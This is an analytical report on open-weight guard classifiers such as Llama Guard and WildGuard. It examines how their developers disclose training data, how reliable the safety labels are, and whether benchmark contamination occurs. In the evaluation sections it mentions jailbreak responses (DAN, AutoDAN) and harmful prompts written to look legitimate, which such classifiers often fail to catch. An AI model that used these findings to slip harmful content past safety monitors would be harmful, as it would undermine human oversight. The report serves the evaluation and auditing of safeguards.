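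WildGuard also depends on undisclosed data, because Ai2 built it on Mistral 7B, and Mistral AI has not published that model's pretraining data (the text from which a language model first learns). Rao and colleagues also trained a version from OLMo, an Ai2 language model with public pretraining data. Its average F1 on the public benchmarks was 0.859 for prompts and 0.797 for responses, compared with 0.861 and 0.824 for the Mistral version. Ai2 could therefore have released a guard classifier trained entirely on public data with a small loss in performance, though the labels would still have come from GPT-4.

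### Other guard classifiers

Llama Guard is one of several guard families with open weights. The table compares what their developers have disclosed. "No known release" means the developer is not known to have published the training examples.

| Guard family | Weights | Description of the training data | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Open | Sources and methods; few totals after the first version | Not released |
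| ShieldGemma (Google) | Open | Method described in a paper | Not released |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Open | Detailed, including the annotators and their guideline | No known release |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Open | Described in a technical report | No known release |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Open | Little detail | No known release |
| Shieldstral (Mistral AI) | Open | Public datasets and synthetic pairs | No known release |
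| Nemotron safety guards (NVIDIA) | Open | Sources and labelling models named | Released |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | Open | Counts by source, generation and labelling prompts | Released |

Only two of these eight families come with their training examples. The proportion was similar in mid-2024, when Rao and colleagues compared moderation tools and found training data available for three of the nine with open weights. Meta is therefore not unusual in keeping Llama Guard's data private, but it discloses less than some other developers about what the data contain.

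IBM disclosed a lot about the annotation behind Granite Guardian without publishing a single example. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) lists 18 annotators with their gender, education, ethnicity and region, and in most cases their age. It also prints the guideline they followed and reports how often they agreed in each category. Three annotators independently labelled each pair.

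The same researchers also explain how they chose what to label. They started with 7,000 pairs, combining prompts from hh-rlhf with responses from three language models. They then used an early version of the classifier to find 1,000 examples on which it was nearly undecided, and had people label those too. The annotators also labelled about 2,000 synthetic pairs. Meta has never given this much detail about Llama Guard. An auditor could give Granite Guardian's printed guideline to new annotators and compare their judgments with the classifier's, but would still not have the labels it was trained on.

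Mistral AI released Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier, in August 2026. It answers a yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether the content promotes violence, so the operator can write a new policy without retraining the model. In *Shieldstral* (2026), Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues attribute much of the model's performance to how they combined existing datasets that used different labels.

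According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the company converted public safety datasets into a single format and adjusted how strict the labels were for each source. It also had a language model rewrite safe texts so that they violated one policy but not a very similar one. An outside auditor could download public datasets like these and still not have Shieldstral's training data, because the conversion, the adjustments and the rewritten texts all affect what the classifier learned.

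NVIDIA is the exception among the large companies. *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025) names and links the dataset behind NVIDIA's multilingual classifier, which the company offers for commercial use. The dataset covers nine languages and combines English examples from Aegis 2.0, translations of them, and new synthetic examples. Qwen3-235B, a language model from Alibaba, labelled the new examples. Qwen3-235B's training data are not public, but its weights are, so an auditor who doubts a label can run the same model on the same text, which is not guaranteed with GPT-4.

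## Label quality: whether the labels are right

Anyone can read the labels in WildGuardMix and Aegis. To assess whether those labels are right, researchers can measure how often annotators agree, or label the items again and compare. The results are easy to misread because people dispute labels for different reasons.

### Errors, disagreements and policies

In one exchange from JailJudge, a dataset for testing whether classifiers recognise harmful answers, a user asks how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The assistant answers that the mixture can help regulate blood sugar and explains how to prepare it. JailJudge labels the exchange "safe". Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) argue in *CourtGuard* that the label should be "unsafe", because an MLCommons policy prohibits false information that may cause public harm.

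The "safe" label could be an error. Perhaps the annotator had a rule against such advice but skimmed the answer, and would change the label after a second look.

The label could also reflect a reasonable disagreement. Given the same rule, one careful person might consider the recipe a harmless folk remedy, while another might worry about a diabetic who stops taking insulin. Checking their work won't resolve the disagreement unless someone makes the rule more precise.

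The labels could also differ because they follow different policies. None of the six harm categories in Llama Guard 1's taxonomy covers medical advice, so "safe" would be correct under it. Llama Guard 2 added a Specialized Advice category, which would make "unsafe" the better label.

An auditor who counts all such cases as errors will overstate how many mistakes the annotators made. To tell which ones are errors, the auditor needs the labelling guideline and preferably every annotator's vote, in addition to the final label.

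### How kappa works

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of items that get the same label from everyone. It flatters annotators when most items are of one kind, since two people who call nearly everything safe will usually agree even if they pick their few unsafe items at random. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement one would expect if the annotators handed out their labels at random, in the proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 prompts and agree on 90 of them:

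| | Evenly split prompts | Mostly safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" labels from each annotator | 50 | 10 |
| p_o | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| p_e | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 |
| κ | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

In the mostly safe set of prompts, the annotators agree on only five unsafe ones, and each flags five more that the other considers safe. Their raw agreement is still 90%, but their agreement on unsafe prompts is poor for anyone who wants to catch them.

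Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators by counting how many pairs of them agree. Suleymanov and colleagues report it for responses that three people labelled. On responses to a jailbreak called DAN, the annotators were unanimous 92% of the time, but kappa was only 0.527. On responses to AutoDAN, a different attack, they were unanimous 83% of the time, and kappa was 0.773. If all three people judged every response, these figures imply that about 94% of the DAN labels were the same, while the AutoDAN labels were split almost evenly.

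Kappa is undefined when every label is the same, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Judging by the classifiers' scores, this happened in two of the nine sets that Suleymanov and colleagues labelled, yet they report a kappa of 1.000 for both. Without those two sets, their average kappa would fall from 0.786 to about 0.72.

### How far annotators agreed

Rao and colleagues report annotator agreement on WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix, as Fleiss' kappas of 0.55 for whether a prompt is harmful, 0.72 for whether a response is a refusal, and 0.50 for whether a response is harmful. If about half the prompts were harmful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that the three annotators were unanimous on roughly two thirds of all prompts and split two to one on the rest. This is approximate, partly because annotators could also answer "unsure". Three different annotators might well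 have reached a different majority on many of the split prompts.

Rao and colleagues used the majority vote as the label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. They then ran GPT-4 on the test set and inspected the items where its label differed from the majority's. This would catch many mistakes, but not those where GPT-4 gave the same wrong label as the majority.

In the sample of 500 training items that people checked, GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' vote on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal. The usual 95% margin for the middle figure is:

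1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500) ≈ 0.034

The true rate of agreement on response harm is therefore probably between 79% and 85%. If the 35,642 synthetic prompt-response pairs in the training set resemble the sample, a majority of annotators would disagree with GPT-4's response label for between 5,200 and 7,600 of them. Not all of these disagreements would be errors by GPT-4. The annotators also agreed least with one another on response harm, so GPT-4 must sometimes have sided with a reasonable minority.

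Ghosh and colleagues report about 74% annotator agreement for Aegis 2.0 but don't name the statistic. If this is raw agreement on "safe" or "unsafe" and the items were evenly split between the two labels, kappa would be about 0.48, close to WildGuardTest's figure for response harm. If the 74% is a kappa, the annotators agreed much more. The researchers also divided the data into 11 batches and audited 10–15% of each.

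The agreement figure doesn't cover the three language models that voted on responses: Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral NeMo and Gemma 2 27B. Mistral AI made the first two, so they could outvote Gemma wherever they share a blind spot. The rule for harm categories was looser, since the final label included every category that any of the models named.

Ghosh and colleagues found that training on the jury's labels worked substantially better for response classification than reusing the whole conversation's label. This is good evidence that the jury improved on a crude alternative, but it doesn't show how often careful annotators would overrule the jury.

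*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, gives some idea of how reliable such juries are. Five language models labelled each item according to a written rule, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four models agreed. Even after this filtering, human annotators matched the labels only 81.6% of the time on average.

For Granite Guardian, IBM published agreement separately for each category. The table rounds the figures and starts with the category on which annotators agreed least about responses:

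| Category | Agreement on responses | Agreement on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| AI refusal | 0.69 | – |
| Other | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Sexual content | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Profanity | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Violence | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bias | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Unethical behaviour | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Padhi and colleagues don't name the statistic behind these figures either, so they can't be compared directly with WildGuardTest's kappas, but the differences between categories are still informative. Agreement was lowest on jailbreaking, which the guideline defines as manipulating an AI system. One of their examples of a jailbreaking prompt is a question about the rules people commonly use for their passwords, which doesn't obviously manipulate anything. Annotators who saw many prompts like this would have had good reason to disagree.

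Refusals were also among the hardest items for IBM's annotators, but WildGuardTest's annotators agreed on refusals more than on anything else. This may be because WildGuardTest's annotators answered a separate question about refusal, while IBM listed it as one category alongside violence, profanity and the others.

### What relabelling has found

*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that, on average, 3.4% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular datasets outside AI safety, including collections of images and product reviews. Correcting them changed how some models ranked. Researchers who relabel safety datasets report much higher figures, but they usually count more than just errors.

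The figures from Suleymanov and colleagues come closest to an error rate. They changed 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in a sample from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers, and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in a sample from ToxicChat. They changed a label only if three human reviewers agreed. But the reviewers looked only at items that the researchers' own system had flagged, so the figures leave out any mistake that the system shared with the original annotators.

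However, Suleymanov and colleagues attribute the label changes partly to mismatched taxonomies, ambiguity, and uncertainty about whether a label applied to the prompt, the response or both. Some of the original labels were therefore probably right under the rules their annotators followed.

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel 48,218 texts from public datasets and private company data. Gemini changed 10,079 labels (20.9%), 9,738 of them from violation to acceptable. The researchers, who work for a company that develops guard classifiers, had found that many original labels relied on keywords and ignored context. That would explain why most changes went in one direction, but so would Gemini applying a more permissive policy.

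Avinash and colleagues checked samples of the label changes but don't report what share they confirmed. They write that every image originally labeled a violation kept that label, yet they count 2,104 images that changed from violation to acceptable. The figures therefore seem to include changes that Gemini proposed but the researchers didn't accept.

*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), an even larger project, used the language model GLM-5.1 to relabel 1.9 million items from existing safety datasets and kept 58.46% of them. That percentage does not measure how many of the original labels were right. When the model contradicted an original label, it judged the item three more times. If it gave the same answer each time, an expert checked the new label. If its answers varied, the item was labeled "Borderline".

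According to this description, the researchers dropped an item only if an expert rejected the model's new label. But experts can hardly have rejected almost 800,000 labels one by one, so the researchers probably applied other filters too. The share they discarded is therefore a poor measure of how many original labels were wrong.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine public datasets, including 9,219 from Aegis 2.0 and 6,939 from WildGuardMix. A label was accepted if three language models from different companies agreed on both the verdict and the harm categories. This settled 20,133 items, and human annotators decided the other 12,327, or 38%. Items went to the annotators even if all three models called them unsafe but chose different categories, so the models must have disagreed on the verdict itself for fewer than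 38% of items.

Mo and colleagues call their benchmark human-annotated, although 62% of its labels came from language models alone. They also don't report how often the new labels differed from the old ones, which would have been the most useful figure for judging Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix.

These studies show that when people or models recheck labels, they often assign a different label to a substantial minority of items, though none of the studies gives a clean error rate for a safety dataset. It would be surprising if Llama Guard's training data had no labels that would change on review.

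Developers can also search for doubtful labels without paying people to read everything. In confident learning, a model trained on other examples predicts each label, and an item is suspect if a confident prediction contradicts its existing label. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges noise in the training labels for Alibaba's guard classifier and describes a similar search. The developers split the data in two and used models trained on one part to judge the other. Where the predictions conflicted, they relabelled the item "Controversial". Anyone can run such a search on WildGuardMix, but not on Llama Guard's data, which Meta has not released.

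### What is known about Meta's labels

Inan and colleagues express "confidence in the quality of the labels" but report no agreement figure or audit result to support it. No agreement figure is known for any later version of Llama Guard.

The Anthropic data from which Meta took its first prompts contains at least one known labelling mistake. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, 2023) shows a conversation, rated at the harmless end of the scale, in which the assistant explains how to make a Molotov cocktail. Llama Guard can't have inherited this label directly, because Meta discarded the original responses and had its red team label new ones. Relabelling was sensible, but outsiders don't know how well the red team did it.

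The counts that Inan and colleagues published allow one small check. They add up to 6,769 unsafe prompts and 7,447 unsafe responses. It is a little surprising that more responses than prompts were unsafe, since the responses were a mix of cooperation and refusal, and refusing an unsafe prompt is normally safe. Pairs with a safe prompt and an unsafe response must therefore outnumber pairs with an unsafe prompt and a safe response by 678. If a quarter of the unsafe prompts received safe refusals, for example, about a third of the safe prompts must have received unsafe answers.

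That is possible, because Meta's guideline is strict in places. If a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, even an entirely supportive answer counts as unsafe unless it links to health resources. But the annotators may also have marked some ordinary refusals as unsafe because the prompts were unsafe. Someone with the data could check by reading a few dozen refusals.

### Comparing new labels with Llama Guard's verdicts

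Since hh-rlhf is public, an auditor could take prompts from it, have people label them under Llama Guard's taxonomy, and compare these labels with the classifier's outputs. The test would be worthwhile, but it could not recover the labels Meta used.

Nobody outside Meta can see the responses, so an auditor can't check the half of the first Llama Guard's labels that apply to them. The auditor could generate new responses to the same prompts, but a different response may need a different label.

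An auditor can see Llama Guard's verdict on a prompt but cannot infer from it how Meta labelled similar prompts. If the auditor's annotators label a question unsafe and Llama Guard classifies it as safe, Meta's annotators may have mislabelled similar questions. They may also have labelled them correctly, but the model had too few examples to learn the distinction. Or they may have followed a rule that Meta never published, in which case neither the labels nor the learning was at fault.

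A correct verdict doesn't prove that the labels were right either. If a model is trained on a hundred similar questions and five are mislabeled, its verdicts will usually match the other ninety-five labels.

An auditor can partly narrow down the explanations, for example by changing the policy, which Llama Guard takes as part of its input, and seeing whether the verdicts improve. Inan and colleagues did this on a set of prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. The AUPRC was 0.837 with Llama Guard's usual categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the input also contained descriptions and a few examples. Some of the original shortfall was therefore due to the difference in policy, although the examples may have helped in other ways.

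Retraining can show whether the model is capable of learning a distinction. As released, Llama Guard 3-8B matched the new labels from Mo and colleagues on 70.0% of items. After they trained it on other items from the same sources, it matched 88.2%. The model was therefore capable of doing better, but the experiment can't show whether Meta's labels were wrong or simply followed a different policy. Some of the gain may also have come from learning patterns specific to those datasets.

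Despite these limits, comparing verdicts with new labels answers a question that matters more to most users, namely how Llama Guard behaves under a guideline they care about. It is especially informative when several classifiers judge the same items, because a bad test label then affects all of them. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, ran such a comparison on prompts from public datasets:

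| Classifier | Harmless prompts judged correctly | Harmful prompts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64% | 94% |
| WildGuard | 92% | 89% |
| Granite Guardian | 92% | 89% |

Both Llama Guard models flagged far more harmless prompts than the others did. Some of the test labels may be wrong, though. Huang and colleagues list 1,725 items from WildGuardTest as harmless, but that is the number of pairs Rao and colleagues started with, including those with harmful prompts. However, GPT-4o-mini classified 96% of the harmless items correctly, so they are unlikely to include hundreds of harmful prompts, and the mistake may be only in the list.

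Other tests suggest that Meta's annotators were not too strict across the board. On their ToxicChat sample, Suleymanov and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught only 26% of the unsafe items and Llama Guard 4 only 44%. Labels that were too strict on every subject would not easily lead to so many misses. It seems more likely that the test sets use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, or that Llama Guard is strict about some subjects and lax about others.

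An auditor can investigate this by sorting the disagreements by subject. If they are scattered, imperfect learning is a plausible cause. If Llama Guard passes nearly every dubious home remedy but flags other bad medical advice, the cause is probably something specific, such as an unpublished rule, a run of bad labels or a lack of examples. The auditor could then ask Meta how its annotators labelled home remedies, which Meta could look up without releasing the data.

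## Contamination: whether the training data contains the test questions

An auditor who wants to compare Llama Guard's classifications with careful new labels should avoid items that were in Meta's training data. Those items are hard to identify without the data.

### What a training set and a test set can share

Suppose a benchmark item consists of a question about how burglars choose houses, an answer that lists the signs of an empty home, and the label "unsafe". A training set might contain the same question with a different answer, the same question and answer with a different label, or the whole item.

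In prompt classification, a test item is just a prompt and its label, so a model that learned both could give the right label from memory. In response classification, the label depends on the response. A model whose training data included the prompt but not the response may have learned that responses to that prompt tend to be unsafe, but it still has to classify an unfamiliar response.

Contamination inflates a score much more when the training data contains the test labels as well as the questions. If the training labels conflict with the benchmark's, contamination can even lower the score, because the model has learned answers that the benchmark counts as wrong. This could happen with Llama Guard, since Meta labelled Anthropic's prompts under its own taxonomy.

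### The overlap that Meta found

Meta itself disclosed one overlap, between Llama Guard 2's training set and the test portion of BeaverTails-30k, a public dataset of 30,207 question-answer pairs. The disclosure is in the model card, which *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* reproduces. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *BeaverTails* how they took the opening questions of Anthropic's red-team conversations, had the language model Alpaca-7B write several answers to each, and had crowdworkers judge the pairs.

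Meta explains that both teams started from hh-rlhf but may have used different splits, so a prompt in Meta's training portion could appear in the test portion of BeaverTails. Meta therefore made its own split of BeaverTails-30k, following the training/test split of the Anthropic data behind its internal sets, and used this new split for the scores in the card.

Meta does not say how many items overlapped, or whether it compared only questions or whole question-answer pairs. The overlap was probably mainly in the questions, because Alpaca-7B wrote the answers in BeaverTails, while Meta's own models wrote those for the first Llama Guard. Different people also labeled the answers, and more answers count as unsafe in BeaverTails than under Meta's policy. Any inflation was therefore probably modest.

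The published scores don't establish whether the overlap raised the models' results. If it had helped much, both early Llama Guard models should have done worse on Meta's new split than on the public one. Llama Guard 1 did, with an F1 of 0.599 on Meta's split against the 0.671 that Rao and colleagues measured on BeaverTails. But Llama Guard 2 did slightly better on Meta's split, with 0.736 against 0.718. The two teams may have used different settings as well as different test items, so the comparison could easily miss a small effect.

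Meta also trained Llama Guard 2 further on the BeaverTails training data, which raised its F1 from 0.736 to 0.852 and its false positive rate from 0.059 to 0.101. If the new split worked as intended, none of this gain came from test questions. The model had learned the standard used to label BeaverTails examples safe or unsafe. So a model can gain more than eleven F1 points on a benchmark without contamination, by learning from similar examples with the same kind of labels.

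Anyone else who trains and tests on BeaverTails should also check whether their split puts the same question in both sets. All or nearly all questions in BeaverTails-30k have at least three answers. If someone randomly puts a tenth of the question-answer pairs in a test set, a three-answer question with one pair there has a 99% chance (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) of having at least one other pair in the training set. Meta's method avoids this overlap if it keeps all the answers to a question in the same set.

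### Whether outsiders could have found it

Meta describes its new split in the card but doesn't link to it or list the items. An outsider could try to rebuild the split by looking up each BeaverTails question in Anthropic's files. At least the harmlessness data has a public split. Google Dataset Search lists a cleaned copy of hh-rlhf with 42,394 harmlessness conversations in the training file and 2,304 in the test file.

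The rebuilt version would be incomplete. Ji and colleagues added context to questions that seemed too short or unfinished, and a search for exact matches would miss those. They also took questions from the red-team transcripts, and some of those questions may not appear in the harmlessness files.

Outsiders could have suspected the overlap by December 2023, when Inan and colleagues named Anthropic's conversations as the source of their prompts. Ji and colleagues had named the same source five months earlier. But outsiders could not confirm the overlap, because only Meta could search the training set.

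### The same prompts in five datasets

BeaverTails is one of several datasets derived from Anthropic's hh-rlhf. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an independent audit of Anthropic's data, also traces BeaverTails to that source. The table lists several guard classifiers whose training or test data includes Anthropic's prompts.

| Dataset | Prompts from Anthropic's collections | Responses | Labels |
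|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 13,997 first messages | Internal Llama model | Meta's red team |
| BeaverTails-30k | 7,774 opening questions, possibly with some from another source | Alpaca-7B | Crowdworkers |
| Aegis | Prompts from hh-rlhf | Mistral AI model | Twelve annotators |
| WildGuardTrain | 9,491 prompts | None for these prompts | GPT-4 |
| Granite Guardian | 7,000 first messages, then 1,000 more | IBM and Mistral AI models | Three annotators per pair |

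The same question can therefore appear in all five with different responses and labels. Finding it in two of them shows that those two share a prompt, but not that the developers copied a test answer.

Most of the 9,491 prompts in WildGuardTrain pose little risk of overlap with the other sets, because Rao and colleagues took 6,000 of them from the half of hh-rlhf in which people ask for ordinary help. The other 3,491 are the ones to check against BeaverTails, which Rao and colleagues used to test response classification. Of these, 3,099 come from the Aegis training set, 243 from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs and 149 from the harmlessness half of hh-rlhf.

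One experiment gives a reason to run this check. When researchers removed all 9,491 human-written prompts from WildGuard's training data and retrained it, its average F1 for response classification fell from 0.824 to 0.764 on public benchmarks, but only from 0.754 to 0.747 on their own test set of synthetic prompts. This could have happened because the removed prompts included questions from the public benchmarks. It could also have happened without contamination, if human-written prompts prepare a classifier better for other human-written prompts.

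Because the data are public, researchers could separate the two explanations by retraining the classifier twice, once without the prompts that also occur in BeaverTails and once without the same number of other Anthropic prompts. If the first version did clearly worse on BeaverTails, the shared prompts would be the likely reason.

Padhi and colleagues also tested Granite Guardian on BeaverTails after training it on first messages from hh-rlhf. IBM has disclosed how many prompts it took, but not which ones. Outsiders can therefore see the same contamination risk as with Llama Guard, but they can't list the affected items for either model.

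### Estimating the overlap

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many of Anthropic's prompts Meta used. Anthropic released 38,961 red-team conversations. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 pairs and put three quarters of them in the training portion. If they drew the prompts at random from those conversations, the share of the pool in Llama Guard 1's training data is:

0.75 × 13,997 / 38,961 ≈ 0.27

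An auditor who picks 1,000 prompts at random from the same pool should then expect about 269 of them to be in the training data, with 95% of such samples containing between roughly 242 and 297. If BeaverTails-30k also drew its questions at random from this pool, about 2,100 of its 7,774 questions would be in Llama Guard's training data.

The estimate depends on which documents are correct. If Meta drew from the harmlessness data instead, the share falls to 23%, because the pool in the cleaned copy has 44,698 conversations. If the training set had 13,000 examples, as Meta writes in the first model card, and all came from the red-team conversations, the share rises to 33%.

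The estimate depends more on the assumption of random selection than on either figure. Inan and colleagues give no rule for choosing conversations. If their team and Ji's both preferred clearly harmful questions, the two sets would share more prompts than the estimate suggests. They would share fewer if one team worked mainly from the red-team transcripts and the other from the preference data. Repeated questions also complicate the count, because the same opening message can be in the training data through a different conversation.

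The estimate also covers only the first version of Llama Guard. Later versions reuse its training data and add more prompts, but Meta has not published how many, so the share could be higher for those versions.

Even with a good estimate, an auditor would know that each prompt in the pool has about a 27% chance of being in the training data, but not which prompts to remove to clean a benchmark. Removing a random 27% of the questions would leave the contaminated share of the rest unchanged.

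The rate is still useful for working out the worst case. Suppose a classifier labels 85% of a benchmark's prompts correctly, and 27% of those prompts were in its training data with the same labels. Even if it got all of these right from memory, it must have got most of the others right as well:

(0.85 − 0.27) / 0.73 ≈ 0.79

Its accuracy on the new prompts would be at least 79%, so contamination could account for at most six points. The same arithmetic works for recall if 27% of the unsafe prompts are contaminated, but not for F1, which isn't an average over items.

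### Comparing old prompts with new ones

An auditor can also look for contamination by writing new prompts and checking whether scores fall, which doesn't require estimating overlap. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the classifiers may have been overfitted to public benchmarks, possibly because their training data contained the test prompts.

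The comparison is flawed because the new set has a much higher share of harmful prompts than the public set, and this affects the Llama Guard results most. By Young's totals, 800 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones. (The public figures are Young's totals minus the new prompts, because the rows of the dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445.) A classifier that calls nearly everything safe will get most of the 500 harmless public prompts right, but the new set has only 10 harmless prompts for it to get right.

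Across the whole test, Llama Guard 3-8B passed 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught only 21.8% of harmful ones. At those rates, its accuracy would have been 50.8% on the public prompts and 27.0% on the new ones. Its actual accuracy was 51.1% and 24.8%, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets explains nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

To correct for the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the last two columns of the table give the estimated share of harmful prompts that each classifier caught, assuming it passed the same share of harmless prompts in both sets.

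| Classifier | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | about 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 83% | about 44% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | about 50% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |

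The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian remain very large after the correction. But the new prompts differ from the public ones in style and difficulty. Many public prompts state a harmful purpose openly, while Young wrote the new ones to look legitimate. One printed example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). Many annotators would call that question safe, although Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for the labels on the new prompts.

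Difficulty alone can change scores a lot, even among public prompts. For all the classifiers combined, the error rate ranged from 9% to 28% across the categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, but was 57% on a public collection of jailbreaks from real users. Developers had access to both sets, so availability can't explain the difference.

Anyone can test the contamination theory on WildGuard by searching its training data for Young's public prompts. If few or none are there, WildGuard's drop from about 84% to 38% must have another cause, and a similar drop in Qwen3Guard would be much weaker evidence of contamination.

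Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination, and that the gap could come from a different kind of prompt or from overfitting to a style. A better test would use new prompts that match the old ones in topic, wording and difficulty, and include the same proportion of harmless prompts. An unexplained drop would then be stronger evidence of contamination.

Llama Guard 3-8B caught only about 22% of the harmful public prompts. It would probably have caught more if Meta had trained it on those prompts with "unsafe" labels, so there is no sign of such training in these results. The low figure may partly reflect Young's test set-up, which used custom system prompts and a set of rules to interpret each model's output. Huang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught 96% of harmful prompts in their own test. When Young changed the prompt template, the accuracy of the smaller Llama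 Guard 3-1B moved by only 3.3 points, but Young did not test this on the 8B model.

### Membership inference and dataset inference

Membership inference tries to answer the question directly, by testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The auditor gives the model the text and records the probability it assigns to each token. The average of the negative logarithms is called the loss:

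loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens, and a low loss means the model predicted the text well. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the auditor sets a threshold and treats texts with a loss below it as likely members of the training set.

Loss is an imperfect sign of contamination because some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. "How do I reset my password?" will have a low loss in almost any language model. A long and unusual question may keep a high loss even after the model has trained on it once.

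Dataset inference reduces this noise by testing many texts together. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The auditor takes a suspect set, such as the questions in a benchmark, and a reference set of similar texts that cannot have been in the training data.
2. For each text, the auditor computes several scores, such as the loss and the loss relative to how far a compression program can shrink the text.
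3. Using part of both sets, the auditor fits a simple classifier that combines the scores to tell suspect texts from reference texts.
4. The auditor applies it to the remaining texts and tests whether the suspect ones look more like training data on average. A p-value below 0.1 counts as a detection.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect set. At a threshold of 0.1, about one in ten tests of models that had not trained on the set will wrongly indicate contamination, even if the test's assumptions hold. The method also requires the two sets to be alike except for whether the training data included them. If the benchmark questions are shorter or plainer than the reference questions, the test may detect that difference instead of contamination.

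In one variant, a language model writes the reference set, so researchers don't have to find one. Another method, CoDeC, puts an example from the same dataset before each text. This usually makes an unfamiliar text easier for the model to predict, but can make it harder if the model has memorised the dataset. The CoDeC score is the share of texts on which the added example makes the model less confident.

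### How reliable the tests are

Zarzecki and colleagues tested these methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where they knew whether the data had been used in training. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Adding up their results by method gives 105 of 144 correct for dataset inference with a real reference set, 25 of 47 with a synthetic one, and 71 of 144 for CoDeC.

Dataset inference did best in controlled tests on Pythia, a family of models with public training data, where it was right in 28 of 32 cases. The reference texts in these tests came from the same sources as the suspect texts. On OLMo 2, Ai2's newer open model, the method was right in 12 of 18 cases, whereas always answering "not in the training data" would have been right in 15. It wrongly concluded that OLMo 2 had trained on two benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues had used each benchmark's test questions as the reference for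 its training questions, and the two sets probably differed in difficulty or style.

Llama Guard is a fine-tuned model, meaning that its developer trained an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The most relevant failures of dataset inference therefore involve fine-tuning. The method missed the training portion of one medical benchmark in every medical model tested. It also often missed the fine-tuning data of a family of Polish models, where some comparisons used only about 1,150 to 1,600 examples. The sets an auditor would want to check for Llama Guard are often no larger.

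Results were better for large bodies of text from a model's original training. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, ask a model to predict the next token at selected points in a document, first with the document alone and then with similar documents placed before it. They count how often the added context corrects a wrong prediction and how often it makes a correct one wrong. Across eleven models, the method separated datasets used in training from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95. The AUC is the chance that a dataset used in training scores above an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple loss test reached 0.59.

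These figures may somewhat overstate how well the tests work, because the unseen datasets were all newer than the models and could differ from the older ones in topic or vocabulary. They also apply only to whole datasets. Lau and colleagues note that tests of single items do little better than chance on a model's original training data, partly because the model went through most of it only about once. Inan and colleagues also trained Llama Guard for about one pass over its data, so an auditor probably can't tell reliably whether any single prompt was included.

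The method still detected data from the original training after developers had fine-tuned the models. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.86 for one OLMo model and stayed the same or rose for the others. A similar test might therefore show whether the Llama model underlying Llama Guard learned from the text of a public benchmark. Test questions can also reach a guard classifier this way, but a positive result would not show that Meta used them to train the guard itself.

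### What changes for a model that outputs a label

All of these tests were designed for models that learn to predict long texts, whereas Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard to output "safe" or "unsafe" and sometimes a category code. Developers who fine-tune a model this way often calculate the loss only on the output, but Inan and colleagues do not say whether they did. If they did, fine-tuning did not train Llama Guard to predict the words of the prompts, and the probabilities it gives to those words carry little information about which prompts Meta used.

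That leaves the verdict, which is a single token. In the Linux example, Llama Guard gave "unsafe" a probability of about 0.00004, so the loss on the correct label was close to zero. Almost any harmless question about computers would produce the same result, whether Meta had trained on it or not.

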